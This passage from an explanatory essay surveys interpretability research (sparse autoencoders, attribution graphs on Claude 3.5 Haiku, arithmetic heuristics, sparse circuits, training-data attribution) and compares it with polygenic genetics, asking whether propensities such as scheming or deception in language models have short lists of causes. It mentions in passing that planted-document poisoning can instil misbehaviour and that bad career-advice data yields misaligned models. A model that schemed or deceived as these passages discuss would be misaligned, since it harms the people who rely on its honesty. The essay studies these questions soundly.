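features: *z* = max(0, *Wx* + *b*)

reconstruction: *x̂* = *Dz*

loss = |*x* − *x̂*|² + *λ*(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₘ)

The number of features, *m*, is usually much larger than the number of entries in *x*. The first part of the loss rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most features to zero, so the autoencoder reconstructs each activation from a few features. Each column of *D* is one feature's direction. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

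An autoencoder with three features could recover A, B and C in the example above, but autoencoders reconstruct real activations with some error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) uses two common measures of this error. One is the share of the variance in the activations that the reconstruction explains. The other, loss recovered, is based on how much worse the model's predictions become when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. Suppose the model's loss is 3.0, rises to 10 if researchers set the activation to zero, and rises to 3.3 if they use the reconstruction. The autoencoder then recovers (10 − 3.3)/(10 − 3.0), or 96 percent, of the loss. Even so, a loss of 3.3 might be typical of a much smaller model.

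Larger autoencoders make smaller errors, but part of the error may differ in kind from the rest. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels and Smith (2024) found that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error and more than 90 percent of its size. Compared with the predictable half, the other half seems to contain fewer features that the autoencoder has yet to learn, and new autoencoders trained on it did worse. It still causes a proportional share of the damage to the model's predictions.

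A feature that looks meaningful is weak evidence of what a network has learned. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, collect cases in which interpretability methods produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Heap and colleagues, for example, trained sparse autoencoders on random transformers and found features that seemed interpretable. Méloux and colleagues fed 300 sentences from film reviews to a BERT model with random weights and trained a simple classifier on its activations. The classifier predicted whether a review was positive better than chance. Méloux and colleagues recommend running every method on a randomised copy of the network as a control.

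### Tracing a computation through features

Identifying the features at one layer doesn't show how they arose or how they affect later layers. To find out, Ameisen and colleagues trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder. It reads the activation that enters each MLP and predicts the MLPs' outputs, again with only a few active features. A feature that reads from layer 5 can contribute to the predicted output of layer 5 and every later layer. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a "replacement model" whose features people can often label.

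The replacement model makes errors, which Ameisen and colleagues correct separately for each prompt. They add the missing part of each MLP's output as an "error node", which nobody can interpret. They also copy the attention patterns, which determine how much each head draws on each earlier token, from the original model. The corrected version produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, and the direct effect of a feature *s* on a later feature *t* is simply

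effect of *s* on *t* = activity of *s* × weight from *s* to *t*

Each feature's input is the sum of these effects. An attribution graph shows the features, the words of the prompt, the error nodes and the possible outputs as nodes, with the effects as edges between them.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to activate features that promote the word "Austin". A shortcut that skipped Texas also contributed to the answer.

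They then tested this account in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento, as their account, which had only a handful of parts, predicted.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. Their default settings typically cut the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the share of behaviour explained by 20 percent. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. For one prompt that asked for an acronym, they compared several degrees of pruning. The completeness score is roughly the share of the input to important nodes that comes from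 retained parts of the graph other than error nodes.

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 27 | 0.58 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 236 | 0.87 |

The first 27 nodes account for more than half of the input, and the next 209 add only 29 percentage points. A short explanation can therefore describe the main steps correctly but omit many small contributions that together make up a large part of the computation.

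### How much the graphs cover

Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders of several sizes on Claude 3.5 Haiku and on a small research model with 18 layers. The largest ones gave these results:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
| Features active per token, on average | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

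The errors build up from layer to layer. Without the corrections for each prompt, the replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original only 50 percent of the time. The test was fairly hard because it used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence.

With the corrections, the replacement model's outputs always match the original's, so other tests have to show whether the graph describes the same computation. Ameisen and colleagues deleted features in the original model and measured how much other features changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influences calculated from the graph was 0.72. When they made the same small changes to both models, the two responded similarly one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

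Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say, the mechanisms they describe are only a small fraction of those in the model. The one-quarter figure is informal and depends on which prompts they chose and what they counted as satisfying. But they developed the method, and their estimate suggests that most of what this model does remains unexplained.

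Some of the failures have known causes. The graphs take attention patterns as given, so they don't show why the model attended to one word and not another. In a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to features active on option B but did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year. In another case, the model refused a garbled request for a program that steals passwords. Nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the source of the refusal.

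The graphs also leave out inactive features, of which there are tens of millions on any prompt, though a feature's inactivity can help explain an output. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that make it decline to answer, and familiar names suppress them. If the model invents an answer, part of the explanation is that these features were inactive.

It is also unclear what counts as one mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each feature they found covered only some. The features also became narrower as the transcoder grew, so the number of mechanisms depends on the transcoder's size, just as the number of causes in the training data depends on whether one counts documents or paragraphs.

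Ameisen and colleagues grouped related features by hand to make the graphs readable, because none of the automatic methods they tried was good enough. *ADAG* (2026) automates this step by grouping components according to their roles in the attribution graph, and it generates a plain-language description of each group. Its experiments trace effects through the model's own neurons instead of a transcoder, which avoids reconstruction error. However, the tracing treats the nonlinear parts of the network as fixed, so the effects it calculates are still approximations.

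### Addition by many partial rules

Arithmetic is a useful test because people know short, exact procedures for it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different problem and measured how much the answer changed. They found that a few attention heads carry the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLPs in the later layers compute the answer.

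Only a small part of those MLPs is needed for arithmetic. Llama3-8B still did arithmetic correctly when researchers kept the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers, about 1.5 percent of the total, and replaced the activity of the others with their averages. Addition, subtraction, multiplication and division each have a set of 3,200 important neurons, about 45 percent of which are important for that operation alone.

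Nikankin and colleagues then checked whether each neuron's activity across problems matched any of a list of simple patterns. One neuron was active when the answer to a subtraction was between 150 and 180, for example, and others might respond when the first number is even. An automatic procedure matched 91 percent of the important neurons to at least one pattern. Each of these neurons slightly raises the score of the answers that fit its pattern, and the correct answer usually scores highest because it fits many patterns. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

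Knocking out all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent. The model still solved most of these problems because other patterns supported the same answer. A second test targeted neurons chosen for each problem from several relevant patterns. In Pythia-6.9B, knocking out 25 of these neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero, while knocking out the same number of other important neurons reduced it much less. The model can therefore solve most problems without any one pattern, but it depends on the patterns together. Training data can be redundant in a similar way, since a model can learn the same fact from any of several web pages.

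Ameisen and colleagues found a similar arrangement of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model estimates the sum along one path and computes its last digit along another. A feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" promotes sums that end in 5, while other features promote sums near 92. Together they single out 95, the only number between 88 and 97 that ends in 5.

Interventions mostly matched this account. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model output 98, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should give a number ending in 2, since 6 + 6 is 12, but the model output 91.

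How many causes a correct sum has depends on the level of description. The 3,200 neurons are a tiny share of the network, but listing them would take far longer than stating the method children learn at school. A description in terms of patterns is shorter but less precise, because the patterns belong to a few families, such as ranges, even numbers and last digits. When Llama3-8B got a problem wrong, its heuristics gave the right answer slightly less total support than usual, although no fewer of them were relevant. Predicting which sums the model will get wrong would therefore require knowing how strongly each neuron contributes, which the names of the patterns don't include.

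### Circuits small enough to draw

Networks can also contain very compact mechanisms. One of the best known is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If the text contains "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt", an induction head raises the probability of "Sally". An earlier head marks each word with the word before it, and the induction head finds the word marked with "Aunt" and copies it. The same rule works for any pair of words, including invented ones.

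In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make a network's internal workings simpler. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which strongly discourages training from spreading a concept over many neurons.

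Researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task with the rest of the model fixed at its average activity. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss. Removing a circuit's few nodes from an otherwise intact model severely damaged the model's performance on the task.

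One circuit predicts whether a string in code should end with a single or double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The circuit's main components have 41 connections in total, 32 of which are not used for this task.

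Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the preceding tokens, treating a high average as a sign of a nested list. Knowing this, we can predict that the model will treat a long nested list as flat, because the extra tokens lower the average. Two opening brackets among 40 tokens give an average of 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a flat list with one bracket among 10 tokens. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the model makes this mistake, and found that dense models of similar ability make it too. They could also make the sparse model close a flat list twice by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before it.

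A short rule like this would make a causal account useful, since it predicts behaviour on inputs that nobody had tried. The analysis took a researcher about a day for each of three tasks, which Gao and colleagues had picked because their circuits looked simple. Even so, the description of the bracket circuit leaves out 59 minor components with 1,217 further connections.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond a few tens of millions of non-zero weights, and don't expect them ever to match the most capable models. As an alternative, they trained sparse models alongside an existing dense model, with small networks that translate activations between the two. By changing an interpretable part of the sparse model and translating the change, they could switch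 which type of quotation mark the dense model was more likely to produce. The effect was weaker on a second task, and both tests used only a four-layer dense model.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in sparse transformers can be interpreted one by one, far more than in dense models. This extends coverage beyond a few selected tasks to the network's weights in general. However, the same weight can contribute to many circuits in different ways, so labeling every weight would still not explain how the weights combine.

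### Which examples build a mechanism

Even if a mechanism is compact, the examples that created it may be numerous. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, traced induction heads back to the training data. They used the influence function with two changes. In place of a model's answer, they measured a score *f* for how well the head does its job, and they considered only the head's own weights, *w*ₕ:

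influence of *x* on the head = −∇*f*(*w*ₕ)ᵀ *H*ₕ⁻¹ ∇*L*(*x*, *w*ₕ)

Here *H*ₕ is the curvature of the loss for those weights alone. A high score means training on the example should strengthen the head.

Chen and colleagues tested the scores by retraining four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They scored all the training data from the period in which induction heads form. When they blocked learning from the highest-scoring samples, at most 10 percent of the total, the heads formed later or more weakly. Repeating those samples made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating the same number of random samples had almost no effect.

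The heads still formed after the removal, and the altered models eventually reached about the same induction scores as the others. In the smallest model, the heads still developed noticeably when Chen and colleagues blocked learning from a random 95 percent of the samples. They conclude that the heads form through steady accumulation, and that the influential samples mainly change how fast they form.

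Influence was also spread widely, with the top 10 percent of samples accounting for at most half of the positive total. If they accounted for exactly half, the effective number of causes could be as high as 36 percent of the number of samples, by the same calculation as for Grosse and colleagues' results. The influential samples were spread evenly over training, although the heads appeared rather suddenly. When Chen and colleagues replaced the top samples from the critical period with top samples from earlier or later periods, the replacements worked too.

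Yet the influential samples are all obviously repetitive. They include XML files, LaTeX documents, database rows and nonsense strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". Chen and colleagues had a language model extract the patterns from the top 2,000 samples for the smallest Pythia model and write programs to generate similar text. Adding this text to the training data raised the induction scores of all four models by 10 to 16 percent by the end of the period. For the largest model, this text worked better than text based on that model's own top samples, which raised its score by less than 3 percent.

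Induction heads have a simple mechanism but a very long list of causes in the training data, many of which can be described briefly as repetitive text. A developer who knows this can make the heads form sooner by adding more such text. Preventing them would be much harder, because so much ordinary text repeats itself.

It is unclear how many other mechanisms are this local. Grosse and colleagues calculated how much of each example's influence passed through each layer of their language models. On average, the influence was spread about evenly over the layers, but for some answers it was more concentrated. The lowest and highest layers were more sensitive to exact wording, and the middle layers to themes. Many local mechanisms in different places could produce an even average, but that average gives no reason to expect that one small region controls how a model generalizes.

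The spread also limits what Chen and colleagues' method can find. A sample may help the induction head without changing it, by strengthening the earlier head that marks each word with its predecessor. The scores don't measure such indirect effects. Chen and colleagues considered adding up the influence along the whole path, but the total would not separate a sample's effects on the two heads.

### How hard it is to find the smallest circuit

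Some limits on interpretability are mathematical. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines how much computation it takes to find circuits in MLPs. One such problem is to find the smallest set of neurons that can reproduce a network's output on one input without the others. Checking every set is infeasible, since there are about 2 × 10³⁹ ways to choose 12 neurons from 10,000.

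Adolfi and colleagues proved that deciding whether a circuit of a given size exists is NP-complete, so a cleverer search probably can't always succeed either. A fast method that worked for every network would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast solution, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. If they are right, no fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within any fixed percentage of its size. Under similar assumptions, methods that only have to be right with high probability fail too. Restricting the search to shallow networks doesn't help, and finding a small circuit that works for all possible inputs is even harder.

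Easier versions of the problem exist. One can be solved by removing neurons one at a time, in any order, until the output changes. The neurons left just before the change form a working circuit, and the last neuron removed is essential to it. For 10,000 neurons, this takes at most 10,000 runs. The circuit may contain thousands of unnecessary neurons, because neurons later in the order might also have been safe to remove. Adolfi and colleagues call such a circuit quasi-minimal. They think current circuit-finding methods mostly solve problems of this easier kind, which would explain why the methods often disagree and why their circuits often fail on new inputs.

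These worst-case results rule out a fast method that works for every network, but a method only needs to work for the networks that people train. Deciding whether a logical formula can be true is also NP-complete, yet existing programs solve many practical cases, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest using those programs to look for circuits. Training can also produce networks that are easier to search, as Gao and colleagues showed with their sparse models. Adolfi and colleagues accept that some trained networks may have structure that makes the search easier, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise.

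A search may also find a circuit that accounts for a behaviour without identifying the mechanism the network uses. Méloux and colleagues exhaustively searched tiny networks and found several incompatible circuits for the same behaviour. In larger models, McGrath and colleagues disabled components that seemed important and found that the behaviour sometimes continued because other components took over. An incomplete set of interventions could therefore support two different explanations equally well.

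### Why a short explanation must err somewhere

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves that any explanation much simpler than a model must be wrong about the model's output on at least one input. The paper measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest program that gives the same output on every input. If a much shorter explanation also gave the model's output on every input, it would itself be such a program, which contradicts the definition of the shortest one.

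The proof is sound, but the conclusion is weaker than it may seem. A network might add any two six-digit numbers correctly, except for one million pairs that it gets wrong in no particular pattern. An exact description would have to list all the exceptions, but the explanation "it adds the numbers" would still be right for more than 99.999 percent of the 810 billion possible pairs. The theorem doesn't limit how rare the errors can be or require them to occur on inputs that anyone will use. Rao also shows that explanations can be much simpler if they only have to cover a limited range of inputs.

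The shortest exact program might not help anyone understand the model, because it could be little more than a compressed file of the weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a zip file doesn't obviously make its contents easier to understand. They want explanations that are both short and faithful to the steps of the model's computation.

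Rao also calculates how long an approximate explanation might have to be if all we know about a model is that its output changes smoothly with its inputs. The length can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. For a model with ten inputs, halving the permitted error multiplies the bound on length by roughly 1,000, and language models have far more inputs. But a function that always gives the same output is also smooth, and one number is enough to describe it. So knowing only that a trained network is smooth isn't enough to determine how long an explanation it needs.

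According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalize. They call the conjecture that people can understand these algorithms the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The circuits for quotation marks and repeated words support it for simple tasks. Nobody has a comparable circuit for the propensities that worry safety researchers, and Gao and colleagues accept that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture.

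## How far the inference from genetics to neural networks holds

Nobody has found a short account of how a model comes to scheme or to be honest, and the history of genetics suggests that there may not be one. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander made a general version of this argument in a 2018 Slate Star Codex essay. He recalls that Francis Collins, who led the Human Genome Project, once estimated that about twelve genes were involved in diabetes and expected researchers to find them all within two years. Alexander suspects that other slow-moving sciences also face more causes than researchers expected. He imagines a "polycausal score" for depression that would combine a hundred measurements from each of millions of people, including the zinc in their blood and whether their mothers loved them. He thinks this approach is right in principle but expects that it would be very expensive and fail.

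Applied to neural networks, the argument has six steps:

1. Traits such as height have thousands of genetic causes, nearly all of them tiny.
2. They have so many because they develop in a densely connected system, in which a change to almost any part has some effect on the trait.
3. A network in training is a system of the same kind, with training examples in the place of genetic variants.
4. A propensity such as scheming therefore has a very large number of causes in the training data, nearly all of them tiny.
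5. Nobody can control a behaviour by acting on that many tiny causes.
6. So nobody can control how models generalize by working from a complete list of causes.

Step 1 holds for height but not for every trait. *Advances in the Genetic Architecture of Complex Human Traits* (Arguello, Baroch and colleagues) reports that geneticists at a 2023 workshop urged caution about the claim that every variant affects everything, because some traits have known and fairly specific pathways.

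Step 2 is in dispute. If the lists are long mainly because natural selection keeps large effects rare, we can learn little from them about networks, which do not evolve that way. Step 5 fails if the many causes share a mediator or a short description, as some causes in earlier sections do. But most differences between the two fields concern step 3.

### What takes the place of the genome

Training examples correspond to a person's experience, not to their DNA, so Lillicrap and Kording line up the two fields differently. They divide any account of a brain or a network into principles and data. The principles are the objective (what training rewards), the learning rule and the architecture. In animals, DNA sets these up, and human DNA can hold at most about 6 billion bits. The data are whatever the system takes in from the world, and they doubt that anyone can compress them much. For example,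 adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often carry them, and neither fact follows from the principles. On this view, understanding a network means knowing its objective, learning rule and architecture.

The inference is more convincing for knowledge than for propensities. A tendency to deceive is not a collection of separate facts, so it could have a short description even if the model's knowledge does not. Knowing a model's objective, learning rule and architecture also isn't enough to predict which rule it will learn. Qin and colleagues kept all three fixed and found that models learned different grammatical rules when the training sentences changed.

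If a network's design corresponds to the genome, the closest equivalent of a GWAS would compare many designs. *Multiscale Modeling of Gene–Behavior Associations in an Artificial Neural Network Model* (Thomas, Forrester and Ronald, 2015) compared 1,000 small networks, each with an artificial genome of 126 binary genes. The genes determined 14 properties, such as the learning rate and the number of internal neurons, and each property depended on the sum of 4 to 12 genes. The networks then learned the past tenses of 508 invented verbs.

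The researchers had built the system so that every gene had a causal effect. Yet only about a quarter of the genes had a statistically significant link with performance, and the average gene explained 0.4 percent of the variance. Thomas and colleagues expected the known causes to explain up to 97 percent of the differences between networks, but their best statistical fits explained only about 80 percent, probably in part because the causes interacted. On irregular verbs, for instance, a higher learning rate helped networks with 50 internal neurons but harmed those with 40.

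The small effects are partly a product of the setup, since 126 genes that share the variance equally can each explain at most 0.8 percent of it. The missing 20 percent is more informative, because something like missing heritability appeared in a system that had no measurement error and whose causes the researchers had all written themselves.

The human counterpart of training data would be experience, and research on its effects has been no more encouraging. The behaviour geneticist Turkheimer (2016) thinks later research has confirmed what Plomin and Daniels called the "gloomy prospect" in 1987, the possibility that the experiences that matter most may be accidents, illnesses and other chance events with no pattern to discover. This supports step 4, with the reservation that psychologists lack the kind of complete record of a childhood that developers can keep of a model's training data.

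### Experiments that human geneticists cannot run

Turkheimer blames the failed replications in his field partly on the complexity of human development and partly on researchers' inability to control it experimentally. Networks are much easier to control. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that researchers can measure, repeat and alter a language model's training history and internal operations, which they cannot do with a brain. An experimenter could flip one gene in one of Thomas and colleagues' networks, retrain it with the same seed and verbs, and see the effect directly. This should reveal the effects even of many of the ninety or so genes that the statistical analysis missed.

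Researchers have a better chance of finding the causes of a model's behaviour than geneticists have of finding those of a human trait. But better experiments do not shorten the list of causes, and may well lengthen it, as bigger samples did for height. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that researchers still do not understand neural networks despite their access to them. For large models, the cost of retraining also limits this advantage over geneticists.

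### Explaining differences and explaining construction

Turkheimer points out that having two arms has a heritability of zero, even though genes build arms, because heritability concerns only differences between people. Arguello and colleagues found a similar split in how geneticists use the term "genetic architecture". Some use it for the number, frequency and effects of the variants in a population, and others for the molecular and cellular steps that lead from DNA to a trait in one person.

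Like a GWAS, a study that trains many models on random parts of the same corpus can explain why the models differ, but it can't detect the effects of what they all share, such as the objective of predicting the next word. An account of generalization has to include those shared causes, so it must explain more than a GWAS does. However, a long list of GWAS variants is weaker evidence for step 4 than it looks, because thousands of variants can disturb a process with only a few main stages.

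As with rare mutations, statistics about differences make other rare but powerful causes look unimportant. Alexander mentions multiple sclerosis, which might explain less than 1 percent of the variance in depression but be almost the whole cause in a few patients. Suppose that one person in 1,000 has an illness that raises their depression score by two standard deviations. The illness then explains

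0.001 × 0.999 × 2² ≈ 0.004

or 0.4 percent of the variance. A developer who has trained a single model is in the position of a patient, and wants to know what caused the behaviour in this one case.

### Weak and strong explanation

Turkheimer calls most of what behaviour genetics has found "weak genetic explanation". People with more similar genes are more similar in almost everything, including whether they divorce, but it doesn't follow that divorce has a genetic mechanism. He compares this to finding that cities with similar populations have similar crime rates and saying that crime is under "demographic influence".

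A strong genetic explanation identifies the mechanism. In Huntington's disease, one mutation causes both dementia and involuntary movements, which would otherwise have no obvious reason to occur together. A strong explanation could also involve several genes, if researchers could count them and trace what they do.

Turkheimer thinks the gene is usually the wrong level of analysis for complex behaviour. For instance, geneticists spent decades looking for the genetic structure of personality and found the same five broad dimensions that psychologists had already found by studying personality itself. He predicted that larger studies would produce many small findings that depend on context and never add up to a theory. *The Unbearable Incoherence of Heritability*, a later interview, quotes him as saying that everything is still heritable and that nothing resembling a genetic explanation of differences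 in behaviour exists. He accepts that genetics has produced important findings about cystic fibrosis and macular degeneration, but expects such successes to become rarer as behaviour becomes more complex.

Data attribution has an advantage over weak genetic explanation, because retraining can show that a document is a cause and not just a correlate. But a ranked list of 5,900 pieces of bad career advice doesn't explain why a model trained on them would suggest a crime. The persona directions come closer to a strong explanation, because they link different kinds of misbehaviour, much as the Huntington's mutation links two different symptoms. These directions are inside the model, so Turkheimer's diagnosis may apply here too, and the document may be the wrong level of explanation.

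### Large effects without natural selection

Natural selection removes harmful mutations, but nothing in training obviously removes strong causes in a similar way. A web page does not become rarer because it would have a drastic effect on a language model. Training data may therefore contain more powerful single causes than genetics would suggest, and the poisoning experiments with planted documents show that such causes are possible.

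Some routine practices might weaken large effects by accident. Developers commonly delete duplicates and abusive text, and many limit how far one batch of examples can move the weights. But they rarely choose text by its measured effect on a propensity, so these practices filter out large effects much more crudely than selection does.

### The choice of unit

Alexander calls genetics simple, though not easy. Each position in DNA holds one of four letters, so geneticists knew what to measure and how much of it there could be. Training text also has a smallest unit, the token, but a single token rarely matters enough to list as a cause. Documents are larger units, but their length is arbitrary.

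The choice of unit can greatly change the number of causes. Suppose a corpus of a million documents includes 10,000 stories in which a villain boasts about a crime. Together, these stories raise a model's rate of harmful answers by 10 percentage points. Each story contributes equally, through 50 of its tokens, and their effects are additive.

| Unit | Units with an effect | Effect of each, in points | Effective number of causes |
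|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 500,000 | 0.00002 | 500,000 |
| Document | 10,000 | 0.001 | 10,000 |
| First letter of the title | 26 | about 0.4 | about 26 |
| Presence of a boasting villain | 1 | 10 | 1 |

The corpus and the model are the same in every row, but the cause is spread extremely thinly across documents when we trace it to documents, and is a single concept when we trace it to concepts.

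Having few units is not enough to make them useful, as the row for first letters shows. If the titles are spread evenly over the alphabet, deleting every document whose title begins with B removes about 38,000 documents and lowers the rate by only 0.4 points. Deleting the 10,000 documents with boasting villains removes the whole effect. The developer can also use the concept to predict what to expect from a story that was never in the corpus.

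Real concepts are harder to find than this one. "Repetitive text" describes well what builds induction heads, but Paulo and colleagues found no equally good description of the most influential career advice.

Thomas and colleagues' networks show that a well-chosen unit can make a list of causes more stable as well as shorter. When the researchers drew 1,000 new genomes at random, the effects of 39 of the 126 genes changed significantly, compared with about six expected by chance. The effects of the 14 properties stayed fairly similar. Many combinations of genes produce the same learning rate, so a network's particular genes matter less than their combined effect. But the effects of the properties also changed when the researchers made one version of every gene more common than the other, so even a better unit doesn't make the list valid for every population.

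### Computational irreducibility

Another argument, which doesn't depend on genetics, leads to a similar conclusion. A process is computationally irreducible if the only way to find out where it will be after a million steps is to carry out all million steps. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram argues from experiments on very simple learning systems that training selects processes of this kind because they happen to work. He compares it to building a wall from stones that are lying around, where the only explanation for the wall's pattern is that those were the stones available. He thinks a system restricted to processes people can understand would lose much of its power.

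*The limited upside of interpretability*, a 2022 essay, applies the idea to AI safety. It argues that the most efficient way to predict what a complex system will do in some environment is to run it there, and that studying its circuits is unlikely to be a reliable substitute. As a warning, it cites the Human Brain Project, which spent years and a $1.6 billion budget trying to build a predictive model of the brain from the bottom up.

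Neither work proves that language models are irreducible. If they are, that would rule out only shortcuts to exact predictions, just as the formal hardness results for circuits concern only guarantees about the smallest circuit. Coarser predictions might still be possible. A commenter on the essay gave the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Nobody can predict its moves without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win.

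Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested this reply on cellular automata. These are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change at once. A cell's new value depends on its old value and those of its two neighbours, which allows 256 rules. Under rule 146, a cell becomes 1 if the three old values are 111, 100 or 001, and otherwise becomes 0. The result looks random. But three 1s in a row can come only from five 1s in a row, so a long run of 1s loses a cell at each end at every step, and no new long run forms. If we group the cells in threes and record only whether all three are 1, a much simpler rule predicts how that record changes.

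Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse descriptions that follow a rule of their own for 240 of the 256 automata. One of these is rule 110, which is provably irreducible. Its simplest coarse description predicts only that the pattern 01010 will never appear after the start, which is true but of little use. An irreducible system can therefore still allow coarse predictions, but they may not be about anything people care about. Wolfram has the same reservation about the "pockets of reducibility" he expects to find in any irreducible system.

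The usual example of a good coarse description is that of a gas, whose pressure physicists can predict without tracking individual molecules. Lillicrap and Kording object that the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose all trace of their past, while each cell in a brain may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. This objection is fair against a gas-like theory of everything a network has learned, but weaker when the network is trained on bad career advice. Those training examples are partly interchangeable, and the rate of misalignment depends roughly on their average strength, somewhat as temperature depends on the average energy of molecules.

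### What the genetic record can support

Experts can badly underestimate how many causes a trait has. Besides Collins's estimate of twelve genes, Alexander mentions a 1999 study that suggested "perhaps more than fifteen" genes for autism. These estimates are a reason to be cautious about expecting a dozen training documents or design choices to explain why models deceive.

However, a complicated system's behavior can have only a few main causes. A slow computer program may have a million lines but spend nearly all of its running time in a single loop. An operation that takes a thousandth of a second does no harm if the program performs it once, but it takes more than a day if the program repeats it for every pairing of 10,000 items with each other. Programmers measure where the time goes before they change anything, because they can infer very little about this from the program's complexity.

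The evidence from genetics gives good reason to expect that short lists of causes will be rare in neural networks, especially lists of the training documents behind a complex propensity. It doesn't prove that there are none. Some human traits have short lists of genetic causes, researchers still dispute why others have long ones, and a list that is very long when causes are counted in one unit may be short in another.

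## Predicting and steering behaviour without listing its causes

Breeders were changing polygenic traits thousands of years before anyone knew what a gene was, and they still do so without a complete list of causes. Developers of language models can also change a behaviour without tracing it to thousands of training examples.

### The breeder's equation

Suppose the sheep in a flock grow 5 kg of wool a year on average, and a farmer breeds only from animals that average 6 kg. If the heritability of wool weight is 0.4, the breeder's equation predicts how far the lambs will exceed the old average:

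response = heritability × selection differential = 0.4 × (6 − 5) = 0.4 kg

The lambs should therefore grow about 5.4 kg. The other 0.6 kg of the chosen parents' advantage came from things they don't pass on, such as better pasture. Thousands of variants may become slightly more or less common in the process, but the farmer needs only one number, the heritability, to summarise them.

That number applies only to one flock in one environment, and selection gradually changes it, so the equation is reliable for only a few generations at a time. The equation also predicts change only in the trait the farmer selects for. When dairy breeders selected mainly for milk yield, their cows' fertility declined for decades, until the breeders began to select for fertility too.

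Genomic selection, which Theo Meuwissen, Ben Hayes and Mike Goddard proposed in 2001, lets breeders choose animals at birth. Bulls give no milk, so breeders used to wait years for a bull's daughters to produce some. Now they use the DNA and milk records of thousands of animals to estimate the effects of tens of thousands of genetic variants at once, then add up those effects into a polygenic score for each newborn calf. Most of the variants are only markers, and breeders don't need to know which ones affect milk yield.

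Their progress depends on speed as well as accuracy:

gain per year = selection intensity × accuracy × genetic spread / years per generation

Selection intensity is how many standard deviations above average the chosen animals score, and accuracy is the correlation between an animal's score and its true genetic value. Suppose the intensity is 2 and the genetic spread is 500 litres of milk. If waiting for daughters gives an accuracy of 0.9 and a generation of 6 years, the gain is 150 litres a year. Using a DNA score instead might lower the accuracy to 0.7 but shorten the generation to 2.5 years, which raises the gain to 280 litres a year. DNA scores work less well in other breeds, as human scores do in other populations, so breeders keep updating them with new records.

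### Drugs that act on one gene among many

A list of genetic causes can be useful even if it is incomplete and nearly every cause on it has a tiny effect. In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) collected 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease, and checked whether genetic studies linked the target's gene to that disease or a similar trait. Pairs with such a link were 2.6 times as likely to get from the first human trials to the market. If 9 percent of pairs without a link reached the market, about 23 percent of pairs with one would.

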